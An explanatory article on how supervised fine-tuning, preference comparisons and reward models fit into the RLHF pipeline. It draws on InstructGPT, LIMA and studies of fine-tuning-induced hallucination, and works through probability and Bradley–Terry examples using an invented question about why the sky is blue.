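# Supervised fine-tuning in the RLHF pipeline: demonstrations, preference data and the reward model as a proxy for human preference

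## The pipeline from pretrained model to assistant

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgments of its outputs. Developers of language models use it, usually after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), to turn a system that has only learned to predict text into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. In SFT, the model learns to imitate demonstrations, which are prompts paired with answers written by a person or a stronger model. In RLHF, people compare answers to the same prompt, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and reinforcement learning then makes answers that the reward model scores highly more probable.

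During reinforcement learning, the reward model's score replaces human judgement. The score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that training optimises in place of human preference itself. The assistant's quality depends on how well the score tracks that preference. It also depends on the SFT model, because reinforcement learning starts from that model and can only reward answers it has some chance of producing. Researchers have since built methods that omit the reward model or SFT, which makes it possible to examine what each part does.

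### What a base model does with a question

During pretraining, a model learns from an enormous collection of text split into tokens, which are words or parts of words, such as "learn" and "-ing". Training adjusts the model's parameters so that, at each position in the text, it gives more probability to the token that actually comes next. Meta trained Llama 3, for example, on more than 15 trillion tokens, with a vocabulary of 128,000 distinct tokens (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*). The resulting model, before any further training, is called a base model.

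A base model continues a question as if it were the opening of a document, producing whatever tends to follow such an opening in the training text. This is often an answer, but in exam papers and lists of essay topics, the next line is likely to be another question or a set of answer options.

In January 2022, Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, used one prompt to show journalists how a pretrained model can continue a request instead of answering it. According to Kahn's *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”* (2022), if a user asks GPT-3, OpenAI's base model of 2020, to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, it may produce similar requests, such as one to explain climate change to a six-year-old. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), the same prompt leads to gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, and Leike compares the behaviour to guessing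 how the text would continue on a random webpage.

Those examples are illustrations from someone explaining a new product. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, includes real outputs from GPT-3. Asked in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, GPT-3 produced three more story prompts in French. Asked about the purpose of a list in a piece of code, it produced four multiple-choice options without picking one. The team chose these prompts to show the behaviour, and they note that GPT-3 answers the code question about half the time.

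A base model can therefore often answer a request already, but it spreads its probability over many kinds of continuation, and a good answer is only one of them. Web text is also full of errors and abuse, which an accurate predictor will reproduce. Ouyang and colleagues call the prediction objective "misaligned" for these reasons, and argue that making the model bigger does not by itself fix the problem. Prompting helps somewhat. Two members of the team each spent an hour competing to find the best text to put before a request so that GPT-3 would treat it as an instruction. Labelers (the people OpenAI paid to write and judge answers) preferred outputs produced with such a prefix to those without one.

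OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) draws a strong conclusion from this: fine-tuning mostly "unlocks" capabilities that GPT-3 already had. The argument rests on how little computation fine-tuning used. According to Ouyang and colleagues, the largest SFT model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations per second for a day) and the largest reinforcement-learning model took 60, against 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. Less than 2% of the computation leaves limited room to teach anything new. This is a reasonable inference about a 2022 model, but the amount of computation doesn't measure what the base model could do before fine-tuning.

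### Policies and the distance between them

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. For language models, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) treats the prompt x as the situation and a whole answer y as the action, so π(y | x) is the probability of producing that answer to that prompt. The base model, the SFT model and the finished assistant are all policies that differ in the probabilities they give to answers.

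A language model produces one token at a time, so the probability of a whole answer is a product. For an answer of m tokens:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

Suppose an answer has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, each conditional on the text before it. The probability of the whole answer is the product, 0.18. Such products shrink quickly as answers get longer. A hundred tokens at 0.9 each give about 0.00003, so researchers work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. Because the probabilities are multiplied, a small change in training can also have a large effect on behaviour. Right after a question mark, for example, one token begins an explanation and another begins a new question, and the probabilities at that position affect the probability of every answer that could follow.

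Developers also need a measure of how far training has moved a policy. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new policy π and an older one π₀, on a given prompt, it is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y | x) · log [ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

where the sum runs over all possible answers. Take a prompt with only two possible answers. The old policy gives each of them 0.5, and after training the new policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1. With natural logarithms the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), which is 0.529 − 0.161, or about 0.37. If the two policies agreed exactly it would be zero. It is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because direction matters: swap the roles of the two policies in this example and the result is about 0.51.

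KL divergence is the average log ratio over the answers that the new policy produces. An answer adds a lot to the average if the new policy produces it often and the old one almost never did, but adds almost nothing if the new policy has stopped producing it. A real prompt has too many possible answers to sum over, so training programs estimate KL divergence by sampling answers from the new policy and averaging their log ratios.

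### The steps, as InstructGPT took them

InstructGPT is an old system now, but Liu and colleagues still present its order of steps as typical. OpenAI started with too few prompts because people seldom sent plain instructions to GPT-3, so it had its labelers, about 40 contractors, make up tasks and write the answers. It trained a first model on these demonstrations alone and opened it to customers as a beta in early 2021. Customers then sent the kinds of requests an assistant has to handle, and OpenAI collected them for the full pipeline. It notified users, took at most 200 prompts from each, and filtered out personal information.

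That pipeline used three sets of training prompts, of roughly 13,000, 33,000 and 31,000. The exact counts are these:

| Training | Prompts | From labelers | From customers | What labelers supplied for each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | a demonstration |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | a ranking of several answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | none | 31,144 | nothing |

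In the first step, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), OpenAI trained GPT-3 to give more probability to the demonstrated answers. The resulting SFT model treats a prompt as a request far more reliably than GPT-3 does.

Next, labelers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt in the larger set. Most of the answers came from SFT models, and some came from models that had already been through reinforcement learning. OpenAI then trained the reward model on these rankings. The reward model is a network that takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score.

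Reinforcement learning needed only prompts. The policy, which started as a copy of the SFT model, answered a customer's prompt, and the reward model scored the answer. The program then subtracted a penalty that grew as the policy moved away from the SFT model, as measured by the log ratio used in KL divergence. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that keeps each update small, adjusted the policy to make answers with a high net score more probable. In the version called InstructGPT, OpenAI also mixed in some ordinary pretraining text at this stage, because without it the policy had got worse at certain academic language tasks.

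Supervised fine-tuning comes first because labelers can only rank answers that a model has produced. If they had ranked GPT-3's own outputs, they would often have had to choose between responses that didn't answer the prompt, such as a list of questions or a quiz. Once a reward model and a better policy exist, a developer can repeat the process by collecting comparisons of the new policy's answers, refitting the reward model and training the policy further.

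The prompt counts in the table are not directly comparable. Many of the labelers' tasks consisted of an instruction with several worked examples, and OpenAI made more than one SFT prompt from a single instruction by drawing different sets of examples. The 11,295 figure therefore overstates how many separate tasks people thought up. The demonstrations were also short, with a median of 18 tokens for labelers' own prompts. For the rankings, the prompt count understates the number of judgments. Ranking four answers gives six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine gives 36, so there were about ten times as many comparisons as prompts, or more, and they made up most of what OpenAI bought from its labelers by count.

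### Where the method came from, and how people count its stages

The method was used on games and simulated robots before it was used on language. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled up earlier, smaller experiments in preference learning and trained agents for Atari games and simulated robots from comparisons alone. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. A reward model learned from their choices while the agent trained on its scores. Feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions was enough, and about an hour of feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which the team saw no clear way to write a reward by hand. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, had the agent imitate human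 play before learning from comparisons. The demonstrations helped it progress in games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where comparisons alone had brought no progress, and typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. In most of the other games they made no significant difference, and in Enduro, where the human demonstrator played rather poorly, they made the agent's performance worse. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, training models to summarise and to continue a passage in a given style. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) then used it to summarise Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. Ouyang and colleagues name these two papers as the source of their procedure, which they applied to a much broader range of requests.

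This history partly explains why authors count the stages differently. In 2017 the process began with the comparisons. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* starts with a policy that has already had supervised training, then lists three steps: collect comparisons, fit the reward model and optimise the policy. Ouyang and colleagues also list three, but theirs are SFT, the reward model and reinforcement learning, with data collection included in the first two. Zeng and colleagues count two main steps, SFT and RLHF, and include the reward model in RLHF. Liu and colleagues describe a three-stage pipeline and, on the same page, use "two-stage RLHF" for the reward model and policy optimisation, excluding SFT.

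All of them describe much the same sequence of training runs. It produces three networks: the SFT model, the reward model and the final policy. It can also be divided by kind of human data into two stages: imitation of demonstrations and learning from preferences, with the RL step as the last part of the second stage. The division by data is more useful for examining what a model can learn from each kind of data.

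### Four answers to a child's question

An invented example makes the differences easier to follow. A ten-year-old asks an assistant why the sky is blue. Suppose that only four answers are possible, and that the SFT model gives them these (equally invented) probabilities:

| Answer | How it goes | Probability under the SFT model |
|---|---|---|
| A, clear and correct | "Sunlight is a mix of colours. The air bounces blue light around much more than red, so blue reaches your eyes from all over the sky." | 0.2 |
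| B, correct but in textbook language | "The phenomenon is attributable to Rayleigh scattering, the intensity of which varies inversely with the fourth power of wavelength." | 0.699 |
| C, drifts into another question | "Why is grass green? Why is the sea salty?" | 0.1 |
| D, long, flattering, confident and wrong | "What a brilliant question! You must be the cleverest person in your class. The sky is blue because it reflects the oceans…", and so on for several paragraphs | 0.001 |

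The four probabilities add up to 1, as they must in any policy. A real model spreads its probability over a vast number of differently worded answers, so each letter stands for a group of similar ones. B is the most likely because, in this example, the people who wrote the demonstrations knew physics and wrote like physicists. C reflects what remains of the base model's habits. D has almost no probability because hardly anyone would submit such an answer as an example of good work.

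The developer wants A, and the SFT model produces it one time in five. The child's question would appear in a different form in each of the three datasets. The SFT data would pair it with one written answer, perhaps A. The ranking data would pair it with several of the model's own answers, ranked from best to worst, and a sensible labeler would place A above B. The reinforcement learning data would contain only the question, and the reward model would score the model's answer.

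If a labeler ranks nine answers drawn independently from the SFT model, the chance that D is among them is about 0.9%. The reward model will therefore nearly always have to score D without any training data in which a person rejected it on this question.

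## Demonstrations and what imitation teaches

Supervised fine-tuning works like pretraining, by next-token prediction, on a far smaller and more uniform set of texts. For a prompt x and a demonstrated answer y of m tokens, the training program computes a loss:

L = −log π(y | x) = −[ log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log π(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁) ]

It then adjusts the model's parameters to make the average loss over all demonstrations smaller, which makes the demonstrated answers more probable.

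Suppose a model gives the two tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1. With natural logarithms, the first token adds 0.69 to the loss and the second adds 2.30, for a total of 3.00. This equals −ln 0.05, where 0.05 is the probability of the whole answer. The same increase in probability reduces the loss more for the less likely token. Raising the second token's probability from 0.1 to 0.2 cuts the loss by 0.69, while raising the first token's from 0.5 to 0.6 cuts it by only 0.18.

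The model reads the prompt's tokens as context, but the program masks them, so the sum doesn't measure how well the model predicts them. Lambert explains in *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF that the model thereby learns how to respond and not how to ask. In a conversation with several turns, developers either include all the assistant's answers in the sum or mask all but the last.

### Copying the demonstrators' frequencies

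Zeng and colleagues show that minimising this loss is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence KL(πᴱ ‖ π), where πᴱ is the demonstrators' own policy. A model that minimises it therefore matches that policy exactly, including how often the demonstrators write each kind of answer.

Suppose, in the invented example, that 100 people answer the child's question about the sky. Eighty write B, in textbook language, and 20 write A, the clear version. If the model gives A probability p and B the rest, its average loss is −0.2 ln p − 0.8 ln(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.2, where it equals 0.50. A model that gave the clear answer nine times in ten would have a loss of 1.86. The formula doesn't include readers' preferences, so the minimum would stay at p = 0.2 even if every reader preferred A.

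More demonstrations from the same people would only give a more precise estimate of the 80:20 split. Always picking the model's most probable answer would make the output worse, since that answer is B. A developer could delete the B answers from the data, but that requires a judgment of which answers are better, which the demonstrations don't contain.

Because this divergence averages over the demonstrators' answers and not the model's, the loss grows without limit as the model's probability for something they wrote approaches zero. The model therefore has to give some probability to every kind of answer they write, including the poor ones. Reversing the order of the two policies would let it drop some of their habits and concentrate on others, but, as Zeng and colleagues note, that requires sampling answers from the model during training. Real datasets seldom contain 100 answers to one prompt,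 so the model copies patterns across similar prompts. For example, if most answers to science questions are formal, the model will be formal about science.

### What a model learns from demonstrations

Much of what SFT teaches is the format of a conversation. Developers put each conversation in a template, with special markers that show where the user's message begins and where the assistant's answer begins and ends. The model has to predict the end marker like any other token. At the end of an answer, a base model may well go on to another question, as in answer C. After SFT, it will usually produce the end marker, and the program stops generating.

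A few demonstrations can be enough to change this kind of behaviour. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on only 1,000 demonstrations. None of them was a dialogue, yet the model could hold a coherent conversation, and adding 30 handwritten dialogues made it much better at this. Thirteen of the 1,000 demonstrations showed a full or partial refusal of a harmful request. The model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten that had malicious intent.

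The demonstrations also have to resemble the tasks users will ask for. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3 on FLAN and another on T0, two collections of academic language tasks phrased as instructions, using about a million examples from each. On customers' prompts, both models did slightly worse than the SFT model trained on about 13,000 demonstrations. Classification and question answering, which are easy to score automatically and common in such collections, made up about 18% of what customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

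### Why the loss is a poor measure of quality

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained their SFT model for 16 epochs, or passes through the demonstrations. After the first epoch, the loss got worse on validation data, which are demonstrations kept out of training. This is normally a sign that a model is memorising its training data and that training should stop. But they found that more epochs improved both the reward model's scores and people's ratings of the answers. They chose the final SFT model by its reward-model score.

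These findings are compatible because validation loss depends on the probability the model assigns to the wording that a labeler happened to write. Suppose that a prompt has ten equally good answers and that labelers write each of them equally often. An early model assigns each good answer a probability of 0.05 and the remaining half of its probability to bad answers. Its validation loss is −ln 0.05, or 3.00. A later model produces only good answers, with a probability of 0.91 for one and 0.01 for each of the other nine. Its average loss is higher, at 4.15, because nine in ten validation answers use a wording that it rarely produces.

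InstructGPT's result may have had other causes too, but Zhou and colleagues found a similar one with LIMA. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, did not track the quality of LIMA's answers, so they chose a checkpoint from between the fifth and tenth epochs by hand, using 50 held-out prompts.

### What the loss leaves out

A demonstration contains no information about which other answers are bad. If the demonstrated answer is A and the model gives it a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61 whether the remaining 0.8 goes to B, which is dry but correct, or to D, which is flattering and false. Raising A's probability lowers the total for the others, but the loss doesn't specifically target D. Developers can demonstrate what to do in place of a bad answer, as with LIMA's refusals. Zeng and colleagues describe another remedy, self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which trains the model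 to make demonstrated answers more probable relative to answers it has just written. SPIN therefore needs no separately collected negative examples, but it treats all of the model's own answers as worse than the demonstrations, and some of them won't be.

The loss weights every token in an answer equally. Answer A says that air bounces blue light around more than red. If the model gives "blue" a probability of 0.1, the loss on that token is 2.30. The loss is the same if the model gives "around" 0.1 because it puts most of its probability on "about". The first error could reverse the physics, while the second would barely change the meaning. The formula doesn't show how much damage this equal weighting does in practice, since a model may learn the important words anyway.

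The quality of the answers also depends on who wrote them. In the earlier Atari work, agents that imitated a poor player of Enduro played worse. For language models, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller LLaMA model on 2,000 answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, once with filters for quality and style and once without. ChatGPT graded the models' helpfulness on a six-point scale, and the filters raised the score by about half a point. The experiment can't separate the effect of quality from that of style, because the filters selected for both.

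### Errors on the model's own text

During SFT, the model predicts each token from a context that a demonstrator wrote. In use, it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes. SFT is a form of behavioural cloning, which means learning to act from recordings of an expert, and researchers have known about this mismatch since the 1980s. ALVINN, a neural network that steered a van, learned from recordings of human driving. The human drivers never strayed far from the path, so the recordings contained no examples of how to get back to it.

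Answer C shows how this could happen in text. Once the model has followed the child's question with "Why is grass green?", the context looks like a list of questions, so another question becomes the likely continuation. If the model had a 1% chance at each token of making a mistake it never recovered from, 37% of 100-token answers would contain no such mistake, but fewer than 1% of 500-token answers would.

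That calculation is probably too pessimistic, because many unexpected tokens are harmless and a model can correct an earlier sentence in a later one. Zeng and colleagues cite recent theory and experiments in which behavioural cloning did not get worse as tasks got longer. The theoretical guarantee applies when training finds the exact minimum of the loss, which isn't possible for neural networks, and they know of no study of how much the shortfall matters. They also point out that text is a simpler setting than most in which researchers have tested behavioural cloning, because it is deterministic, meaning that adding a given token to a context always produces the same new context. Compounding errors are a risk of imitation, but their size in language models remains uncertain.

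### Demonstrating facts that the model does not know

Answer B states that scattering varies inversely with the fourth power of wavelength. If the base model learned this in pretraining, imitating B gives it practice using the fact. If it did not, SFT trains it to make a precise claim it has no basis for, and it may learn to do the same elsewhere. John Schulman, then at OpenAI, was among those who conjectured that SFT could teach models to invent facts in this way.

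In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested the idea on PaLM 2-S, a Google base model. They asked the model each factual question many times, with different worked examples in the prompt, and classed the fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested each version on other questions.

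The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When the team stopped training at the best point, after five to ten epochs, the unknown facts had done so little harm that removing them barely changed the results. After 50 epochs, the model had learned them all and had become worse at recalling what it knew before. The decline was clearest in a model trained only on unknown facts. On test questions where the base model's most probable answer had always been right, its score fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% after 50 epochs.

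Across datasets and epochs, a linear formula fitted the results well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned)

Both quantities in brackets are shares of the whole dataset. If the model learns everything, the formula gives 44.2% for a dataset of known facts and 36.4% for one in which half the facts are unknown. Stopping early avoids most of the harm in this experiment, but InstructGPT's answers kept improving long after its validation loss had started to rise. Training longer to get better answers may therefore make a model less accurate.

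Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the effect in newer models and investigated its cause. As the models learned new facts, their accuracy on other facts they already knew fell by about 15 percentage points. The team then trained a model on made-up places, each assigned to a real country. Some places had city-like names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. After a million new facts, accuracy on real places had fallen by 39 points with the names but by at most four with the codes. If the model were learning to answer regardless of what it knows, names and codes should reduce accuracy equally. The result fits better with interference, in which a new fact about Bergadena disturbs what the model has stored about cities with similar internal representations.

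The team's remedy penalizes the model when its output probabilities move away from those of an earlier copy. This cut the drop in accuracy from about 15 points to two, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts.

Kaplan and colleagues measured the loss of facts a model once knew. Schulman's conjecture also covers questions the model never knew the answer to, and the evidence for copied behaviour is better for those questions. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites earlier work in which fine-tuned models answered unfamiliar questions by imitating the answers their training data gave for unfamiliar facts. Both mechanisms can operate in the same model.

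Short factual questions are only a small part of ordinary SFT data. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, worked with longer answers that volunteers and crowd workers had written. They split each answer into separate claims, checked whether the base model could recall each one, and built three training sets with different shares of known claims. Each set had the same prompts and the same 302 refusals. They then asked the three resulting models for biographies of 500 people:

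| Known share of factual claims in training | Refusals | Claims supported by evidence | Supported share of all claims made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

Training only on known claims made the answers more reliable, largely because the model declined to write about many of the people. It also produced fewer correct claims in total than training on the 50% set. Reliability was nearly identical in the last two rows, which does not fit a linear effect like the one Gekhman and colleagues found. This may be because a model can learn when to refuse only if its training data contain answers to the questions it knows about and refusals for the rest. The test used one small base model and one dataset, so the shape of the relationship is still uncertain, but the harm from unknown facts has now appeared in several models and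 in two kinds of data.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues concluded from LIMA that if 1,000 demonstrations can produce a good assistant, most of its abilities must already be in the base model. Their superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model acquires its knowledge and abilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which formats to use with people. If the hypothesis is right, a small set of demonstrations should be enough.

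LIMA's training set contained about 750,000 tokens. It had 600 texts from Stack Exchange and the instruction site wikiHow, 150 pieces of creative writing from Reddit, 50 examples from a collection of language tasks and 200 that the team wrote. In April 2023, crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other models. They rated LIMA's answers equal or better in 43% of cases against GPT-4, 58% against Google's Bard, and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* offers further support, reporting strong performance from base models given only examples in the prompt, with no fine-tuning.

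These evaluations relied heavily on judgments of chat answers, in which style can count for a lot. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, compared two fine-tuned copies of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, one trained on LIMA's 1,000 demonstrations and the other on 1,000 worked solutions to school maths problems. On a maths test, the LIMA-trained model scored 14.7% and the maths-trained model 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers to the same problems, using LIMA's instructions for judges, it preferred the LIMA-trained model's answers 84.4% of the time and the maths-trained model's 0.24%. On questions that required several steps of factual reasoning, GPT-4o did favour the more accurate model.

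Raghavendra and colleagues also sorted the models' mistakes by type. Training on 100 examples fixed most formatting errors, but reasoning errors kept falling as the number of examples grew. Accuracy on maths, coding and multi-step questions rose as a power law in the number of examples.

This is strong evidence against the corollary but weaker evidence against the main claim, because worked solutions could either teach a model to reason or help it use an ability it already had more reliably. Raghavendra and colleagues allow for both readings.

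Two papers make the hypothesis more precise. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) measures how long a program must be to get a model to do a task well. For maths, translation and instruction following, a program of a few kilobytes was sometimes enough to adapt a pretrained model. Often, though, strong performance required megabytes or gigabytes before post-training (all training after pretraining) and less than a kilobyte after it. On this account, the ability comes from pretraining, but post-training makes it much easier to reach. *Represented but misread* (2026) finds that post-training left a model's internal representation of a text largely intact but changed how the model used it to answer a question. The change involved early layers and affected the quality of the model's judgments, so it was not limited to output format.

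The evidence supports a narrower hypothesis than LIMA's. Pretraining supplies most of the facts, as models' slow learning of unknown facts during fine-tuning also suggests, and a small set of demonstrations can establish a format. But performing difficult tasks reliably takes more data, and fine-tuning changes more than style.

### Who writes the demonstrations now

According to Lambert, around 10,000 good human-written examples could produce a leading model just after ChatGPT's release, but model-written answers have since become the main source of SFT data. Developers start with good prompts, many written by people, and have a strong model produce variations. The same model or another one then writes the answers, and developers filter the results. People still write demonstrations for tasks that are new or unlike the existing data. Lambert gives health care and law as examples.

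This has allowed the datasets to grow much larger. Lambert puts the SFT data for Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, at about 300 million tokens, 400 times the size of LIMA's. About a year later, the SFT data for Olmo 3's reasoning models came to about 20 billion tokens. Much of the recent growth comes from longer answers, because models that reason step by step learn from demonstrations that include those steps.

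A model that imitates another model copies its frequencies, mannerisms and mistakes. If the other model is larger, its answers may also contain facts that the smaller one has not learned. Becker and colleagues fine-tuned the same small base model separately on Tülu 3's data and on 3,468 crowd-written demonstrations. Evidence supported 34.4% of its biographical claims after training on Tülu 3's data and 36.0% after training on the demonstrations, so the much larger Tülu 3 dataset did not make it more accurate about people. When the model was trained on the base model's own answers to factual prompts, the figure was 34.0%. Those answers drew only on what the base model had learned, but they contained false claims, and fine-tuning trained the model to repeat them.

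## Comparisons and what they say that demonstrations do not

A comparison consists of a prompt, two answers, and a labeler's judgment of which answer is better. Demonstrations lack that judgment. In the invented example, a model that imitated 100 people would reproduce their 80:20 split between textbook explanations of the sky (answer B) and clear ones (answer A). If the same 100 people compared A with B, all of them could choose A, including the 80 who can only write textbook explanations.

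A comparison also includes a negative example, such as C, which drifts into another question and which the labeler ranks below A. But the judgment is only relative. Lambert notes in *Preference Data* that the preferred answer is often just the best of those shown, and that all of them may be wrong.

Christiano and colleagues wanted a method for tasks where people can recognise the desired behaviour but can't demonstrate it, such as moving a robot with many joints and a non-human body. Similarly, someone who can't write a good sonnet may still see which of two is better.

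### Where the compared answers come from

The compared answers usually come from the SFT model or a later version of it, so comparisons are usually collected after demonstrations. In the Atari work of Ibarz and colleagues, the demonstrations were available from the start, while people compared clips of the agent's own behaviour during training. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) used the same order for text, fine-tuning a model on a small set of examples, then sampling its answers to the remaining prompts and collecting feedback on them.

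The SFT model's probabilities determine which comparisons labelers can make. Suppose a program draws two answers to the child's question independently from the SFT model. In 54% of pairs, both answers are of the same kind, usually two versions of B. Another 28% pair A with B, and 0.2% pair D, the flattering and false answer, with another kind of answer. If the SFT model never produced A, labelers could not choose it.

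Developers can get more varied pairs by changing how they sample answers. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta sampled the two answers from different versions of its chat model and at different temperatures (temperature controls how often a model picks less likely tokens). Meta also collected comparisons in weekly batches and used the latest versions of the model to write the answers, because a reward model can quickly become less accurate when the policy starts producing answers unlike those it was fitted to. Lambert calls such data "on-policy" in a loose sense, meaning that it comes from the current family of models. Demonstrations don't have to come from the current models, so developers can write them before any assistant exists.

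### From choices to scores

Labelers disagree with each other, and the same labeler may choose differently on another day, so a useful model of comparisons has to predict the probability of each choice. The Bradley–Terry model gives each answer to a prompt a score, r, and assumes that the probability of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores.

Zeng and colleagues derive the formula from a simple picture of how people choose. A labeler's impression of an answer is its score plus a random error, ε. The labeler prefers answer 1 to answer 2 if

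r₁ + ε₁ > r₂ + ε₂, or equivalently ε₂ − ε₁ < r₁ − r₂.

The probability of this depends on how the difference between the two errors varies. If the errors are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, their difference follows a logistic distribution. The probability is then the sigmoid function, σ, of the score difference:

P(1 preferred to 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))] = exp(r₁) / [exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)]

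Equal scores give 50%. As the difference grows, the probability approaches 100% but never reaches it. In the example, let A have a score of 2, B a score of 0 and C a score of −1:

| Preference | Score difference | Probability | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2 | 88% | 7.4 to 1 |
| B over C | 1 | 73% | 2.7 to 1 |
| A over C | 3 | 95% | 20 to 1 |

The odds multiply, giving 7.4 × 2.7, or about 20. Under this model, the results for A against B and B against C therefore determine the result for A against C, even if nobody compares those two. Conversely, if 88 of 100 labelers prefer A to B, the estimated difference is ln(88/12), or about 2. Christiano and colleagues note that Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way, with the difference between two players' ratings giving each player's chance of winning.

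Comparisons don't determine the overall level of the scores. Scores of 102, 100 and 99 would give the same probabilities as 2, 0 and −1. The added constant can also differ from prompt to prompt, because labelers never compare an answer about the sky with an answer about tax. A score of 5 for the tax answer and 2 for answer A doesn't mean the tax answer is better. Ouyang and colleagues chose a zero point by shifting all scores so that labelers' demonstrations averaged zero, but a single shift can't make the levels of different prompts comparable. Similarly, comparisons among A, B and C are consistent with any score for D.

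### When one score per answer is too simple

Labelers sometimes make mistakes that don't depend on how close two answers are, such as misreading the instructions or clicking the wrong button. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming people choose at random 10% of the time, which changes the formula to 0.05 + 0.9 × σ(r₁ − r₂). The chance of preferring A to C falls from 95% to 91%, and it can't exceed 95% however large the score difference is.

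Giving each answer a single score also rules out cycles, in which a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), people's preferences do form cycles when different qualities decide different comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model also implies a stricter condition, called strong stochastic transitivity. If most people prefer A to B and most prefer B to C, the majority for A over C must be at least as large as each of the other two. The scores above satisfy this, since 95% exceeds both 88% and 73%. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested the condition on choices made by language models and found significant violations for every combination of model and dataset. Those results are relevant when models do the judging, but they aren't evidence about people.

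A group can have cyclical preferences even when each member is consistent. Suppose three labelers rank three correct explanations of the sky, one short, one playful and one detailed:

| Labeler | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | short | playful | detailed |
| 2 | playful | detailed | short |
| 3 | detailed | short | playful |

Two of the three labelers prefer the short answer to the playful one, two prefer the playful answer to the detailed one, and two prefer the detailed answer to the short one. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are all equal, so the model predicts an even split for each pair when the real split is two to one. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, if labelers draw their rankings at random, the probability of at least one such majority cycle approaches one as the number of answers grows.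 The result holds both when all rankings are equally likely and under a model that favours some answers over others. But the cycle may involve only mediocre answers, so the theorem doesn't show that the best answer is usually in doubt.

Divided opinion causes trouble even when preferences don't form a cycle. If half the labelers strongly prefer playful explanations to formal ones and half strongly prefer the reverse, the two kinds get equal scores, just as they would if nobody cared. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that pairwise comparisons alone are not enough to identify the types of labeler or how common each type is, and that doing so takes rankings of three or more answers.

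### Collecting rankings and pairs

OpenAI had labelers rank several answers at a time for InstructGPT, mainly to get comparisons faster, since a ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs. But the training formula used each ranking only as a set of pairs, which discarded the extra information about types of labeler. Rankings also hide cycles in one labeler's preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, because a ranking can't contain a cycle.

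The 36 pairs in a ranking of nine answers are far from independent, since each answer appears in eight of them. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. Each answer could take part in as many as eight separate updates, which had much the same effect as training on it repeatedly. Keeping all the pairs from one ranking in a single batch element solved this and improved the reward model's accuracy on comparisons kept out of training. It also saved computation, because the network had to score each answer only once and the program could reuse that score in every pair.

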